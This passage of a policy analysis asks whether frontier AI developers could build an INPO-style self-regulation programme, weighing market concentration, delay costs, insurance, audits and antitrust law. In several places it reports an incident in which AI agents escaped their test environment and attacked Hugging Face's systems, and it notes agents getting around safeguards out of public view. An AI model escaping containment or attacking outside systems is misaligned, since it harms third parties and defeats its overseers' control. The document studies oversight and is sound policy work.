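| Government backstop | Strong | Grew stronger over time | Depends on the country | A threat until 2011 | Weak in Washington, growing in some states and the EU |

A programme can fail because it lacks a single condition, so we would learn little by counting the favourable entries. The distillers' ban on television advertising met several of the conditions for decades, but it ended soon after one company broke it.

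### How many firms, and who stays outside

A few companies run most American reactors. Taylor and Wolak reported in 2012 that ten utilities owned more than 70 per cent of the country's nuclear capacity. Large chains dominated game sales, and in many countries a few multinationals lead the formula market. The chemical industry had about 1,500 firms, too many for their chief executives to know and embarrass one another.

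On this condition, frontier AI is close to nuclear power. Developing a leading model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025), so few companies can try. Only six signed the Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that a self-regulating group could cover most of the frontier market with a few members.

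Having few companies helps even if they all mean well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. The more people can take a risky step alone, the more likely it is that at least one of them misjudges it. Suppose each company has a dangerous model and, independently of the others, a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 26 per cent with six companies (1 − 0.95⁶) and about 64 per cent with 20.

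Rivals outside the programme are a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. Only start-ups have stayed outside INPO, and they have begun to join. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to do so, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Small game shops that stayed outside the retailers' agreement sold more freely to children but had a small share of the market. Chemical and formula companies outside the programmes could take customers from members, and so can AI companies that didn't sign the Accord.

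No Chinese developer signed it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Some developers also publish open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

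That lag limits how long one company's restraint can matter. Suppose the leading company withholds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. If Epoch's estimate holds, a criminal could download an open model about as capable roughly four months later, without any safeguards the company might have added. Software makers would have those four months to fix weaknesses in their products, which would help, but only temporarily. A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of the company's lead.

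The true lag could be longer or shorter for a particular skill. It might grow if the leader withheld its model, because developers of open models can learn from a released model's answers. The lag matters much less when the danger comes from a company's own work. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI could have prevented that attack no matter how good its rivals' models were.

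Restraint would last longer if the lag grew or if the main Chinese and open developers accepted the same limits. Victor worries that waiting will make agreement harder, because more companies may learn to build frontier models.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at roughly $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. These are unaudited projections from a shorter period, and the two companies calculate them differently. The OpenAI figure corrects an earlier report of nearly $70 billion, which came from investors applying 70 per cent growth to the wrong starting point. The correction lowers the previous section's estimate of the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 from a range of $33 million to $900 million to a range of about $23 million to $640 million.

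At Anthropic's rate, two weeks of sales are worth

$65 billion × 2 / 52 = $2.5 billion.

Delaying a new model holds back only the extra revenue it would have brought in, because the company keeps selling its existing products. If the new model would have added 10 per cent to two-week revenue of $2.5 billion, a two-week delay holds back $250 million in sales, some of which the company will make later.

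The company would lose at most $2.5 billion in sales during the two weeks, but the delay could cost it more in total. If the delay sent 5 per cent of its business to a rival for a year, it would lose $3.25 billion. Managers may therefore worry more about losing customers than about losing two weeks of sales.

Frontier AI companies have also promised to spend a lot. Anthropic anticipates spending $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the years ahead, according to its prospectus, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). That is about eight years of its revenue at the July rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. Price-regulated utilities could much more easily afford to shut down as a precaution.

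Selling shares to the public could add to the pressure, since investors would compare each quarter's growth with the last. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and cited safety concerns. The company's executives have since indicated that it may list in early 2027.

### Does AI resemble nuclear power or banking?

Taylor and Wolak compared the two industries after the financial crisis of 2008. Electricity has other sources, so an accident at one nuclear reactor can close them all, and operators restrain one another for that reason. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

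Banks seem to have had much less reason to restrain one another than utilities did. Many people were angry with Wall Street after the crisis, but the belief that an economy can't do without finance limited the damage to the industry. Banks could also make a great deal of money from risky bets, while regulated prices limited what a utility could gain by running an unsafe plant.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI laws called several incidents "a warning shot to us all" and treated them as a reason to regulate the whole industry (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A serious accident could also turn the public against the industry. US support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979,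 the year of Three Mile Island, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Trout thinks an AI accident of that kind could shrink the entire industry.

The comparison with banking is at least as well supported. No regulation limits the profit AI companies can make by moving fast. Trout notes that administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to the economy and national security, which might lead a government to rescue the industry after a disaster. AI companies' finances are also closely connected. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was lower than they had thought.

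Customers also behaved more like bank customers than like people living near a reactor. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 per cent, and PYMNTS dates that growth from the start of July, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This was a mild test, because the attack harmed few customers and revenue might have grown faster without it. But the sales gave other AI companies little reason to fear that a rival's accident would drive away their own customers.

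For now, the shared reputation of AI companies seems to matter mainly because damage to it could bring new laws, and much less because it could lose them customers. In the condition L < p × S + R, R is therefore large only while new laws seem likely. The other industries also differed in how far their companies shared a reputation. Most people couldn't tell one chemical company from another, whereas campaigners against infant formula singled out Nestlé for a boycott. Game chains had individual reputations, but senators threatened them all with the same law.

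AI could become more like banking as hospitals, payment systems and government offices come to depend on it. A government can't credibly threaten to close AI companies after an accident if the country can't switch AI off. The companies would have more to fear from an accident if customers kept a workable alternative and could easily change suppliers.

### What outsiders can see and auditors can measure

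Outsiders notice a nuclear accident, though they can't see a reactor corroding or read INPO's grades. Chemical plants report their emissions to a public database. Anyone can see an advert for infant formula, but a free tin given to a nurse is hard to detect. Test buyers made it easy to count the game shops' failures.

AI failures are harder to see. About 1,200 agents escaped their test environment in the July incident, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An outside victim can notice and report an attack like that. If an agent gets around a safeguard without leaving the company's own computers, the public usually learns of it only if the company chooses to disclose it. Mandatory incident reporting would help, provided it included failures that harmed nobody. Failures would be even harder to see if companies kept their most capable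 models for internal use.

Auditors also need a standard that stays useful long enough for them to apply it. INPO inspects nuclear plants that run for decades. The infant formula code dates from 1981, and the M rating for games has a simple age limit. The chemical industry's codes were stable, but too vague to require a specific reduction in pollution.

Trout says that AI standards are still very much in flux and that no company has more than a few years' experience with the technology. A test that covers the main dangers of a chatbot may miss what an agent can do with access to other computers. Victor adds that open and closed models may need different checks, because a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

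One answer would be to keep the required level of safety fixed while an independent group regularly updates the tests. Companies then couldn't make an audit easier just because their models had become harder to control. If each company kept writing its own tests, passing them would be weaker evidence of safety each year.

### When safety also makes money

A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple automatic shutdown costs about $10 million. Chemical companies also save money by preventing explosions, though they gain less from reducing fumes. Limits on formula marketing can reduce sales even when they work perfectly. The game shops' age checks didn't raise profit, but they probably cost little.

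AI companies gain from fixing everyday faults. Businesses hesitate to use a system that invents facts, so whoever solves that problem will win customers. Mark Zuckerberg argued more broadly in September that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so companies have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour themselves (Clubic, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

This is much less convincing for rare disasters. A customer can test whether a model writes correct code, but can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. Trout argues that work on such risks brings no reliable competitive advantage, and that companies may neglect it while improving everyday reliability. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority. The result fits his argument, though it can't show how much companies should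 spend.

Even routine safety work can make a product less attractive. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 by describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult. Customers might prefer an agent that slightly oversteps its task to one that gives up. If developers had to pay for the harm their models do to third parties, more kinds of safety work would be profitable.

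### What insurers do about AI

The nuclear utilities' joint insurer charges more for plants with poor INPO grades, and none of the other programmes had an insurer with comparable power. Some buyers favoured certified chemical companies, investors could sell shares in a formula maker that left the index, and parents could avoid a careless game shop, but these penalties were small or uncertain.

Insurers have begun both selling cover for AI and refusing to cover it. Trout lists sellers including the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo and the established companies Chubb and Munich Re. When he wrote in late 2025, their products covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wordings, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion may make a business more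 careful about which AI it buys, but it doesn't subject the developer to inspection.

Private insurance may not be able to cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. That is roughly 16 weeks of revenue at Anthropic's July rate, although the company reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025.

Trout proposes a law that would make the main AI developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The law would also stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for a disaster at any other, so it would have a reason to want its rivals inspected carefully. The mutual could charge a risky developer more or refuse to cover it.

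American nuclear history offers some support for collecting the money in advance. From 1975, the law required reactor owners to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. The owners didn't set up INPO or their mutual insurer until after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout takes this as a sign that sharing a distant cost may not be enough to make competitors police one another.

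Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout expects the insurer's inspections to outweigh this, but insurers have little accident data to set prices with. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though the plant's owners had liability cover from a conventional insurer. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund his research.

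*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the United States caps nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage at the amount of insurance available to the industry. If Congress capped AI liability at $20 billion, a developer would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, unless it feared other penalties.

Business customers could punish AI developers sooner than insurers can, but they didn't in the summer of 2026. Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since the start of July. Customers would have more influence if their contracts let them leave without penalty after a failed audit.

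### A government that can act

The NRC can close a reactor, which makes INPO's advice harder to ignore. Chemical companies came under increasing environmental regulation, and infant formula makers face strict laws in some countries and weak ones in others. American video game retailers faced the threat of new laws until the Supreme Court struck down California's in 2011.

The federal government's position on AI is less predictable. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House advised Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to make AI rules. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable. Fear of cyberattacks had already led them to improvise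 restrictions twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the American government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. The improvised restrictions suggest he slightly overstates this. But a threat influences a company most when the company knows in advance what will trigger it, so a published rule that officials would stop a release after a failed audit would influence managers more than an occasional telephone call. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should strengthen the threat of intervention, but a federal law that cancelled them without replacing them would weaken it.

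### Whether competition law lets rivals slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each loses if it slows down alone. A binding agreement would be the obvious solution if competition law allowed it.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow development. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A law that protects joint research offers only partial protection.

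In September 2026 four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Their complaint relies heavily on Amodei's essay and on the supportive public replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies doing it together, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

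Lawyers disagree about how a court should judge a real agreement between the companies. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told reporters that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies would have been legally safer if they had talked about developing joint safety procedures, with slower releases only a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, so competition law should protect such agreements.

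Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause competition problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this policy doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the biggest companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought existing law could allow safety work and offered to meet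 any company with a specific concern. Altman had written in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before giving the public more confidence in its safety.

Existing law probably lets the AI companies do most of what INPO does, because INPO compares safety practices and doesn't tell utilities how much electricity to sell. But the companies would need to make any joint safety standard a minimum, since promising not to exceed it could be illegal. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

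Without an antitrust exemption, the companies have no legally safe way to promise one another a delay. The American antitrust agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to a submission by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of an investigation may prevent even cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

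The Justice Department could reduce that fear by reviewing a detailed plan in advance, though customers could still sue. A law that set the same waiting period for every developer would reduce it more, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. If the subscribers win their case, companies may avoid even useful safety meetings.

### Proposals for an INPO for AI

Victor wants the big AI companies to form a group that studies new risks and inspects its members, while leaving binding rules and punishment to the government. The group would start with the large companies working in the United States and add others later. He sees Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators as a step in this direction, but thinks it lacks INPO's independence.

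Finding inspectors would be difficult. INPO has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). A utility loses little by lending an engineer to inspect a distant plant, but an AI company would be reluctant to lend a leading researcher or show its methods to a competitor's staff. Victor would instead hire engineers who care about safety and pay them well. These engineers could avoid divided loyalties, but they would need regular access to new models to keep their knowledge current.

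In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, suggests that companies evaluate one another's models before release and agree on abilities that no model should have. Independent auditors would check compliance, and the state would enforce the rules in the background. He accepts that this arrangement could become a cartel or "public-relations theater", and believes private coordination works only under public authority.

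In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body for AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. The industry pays for FINRA, but brokers must join, and it can fine or expel them. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Compulsory membership would bring in American companies that would otherwise stay outside, and fines would increase the penalties, which INPO mostly leaves others to impose.

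Critics dislike giving a private body so much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier complaint in the same publication that such organisations are opaque and unaccountable, but says the model may suit AI because ordinary rulemaking is slow. Large companies could also cope with certification more easily than start-ups and open-source developers. TNW's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports critics' fears that the rules would protect the biggest companies from competition. A body could reduce that risk by charging small developers less and applying its strictest checks only to the most capable models.

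The oil industry's version of INPO lacks one of the features that made the original credible, its separation from lobbying. In 2010 the co-chair of the Deepwater Horizon commission said the commission might recommend an INPO for offshore drilling in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The next year the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies.

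AI companies might try a similar short cut by enlarging the Frontier Model Forum, the association they already fund. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that every major frontier company except xAI belongs to it, but that membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority or government oversight. The forum would need inspectors its members couldn't dismiss, and a way to bring in xAI.
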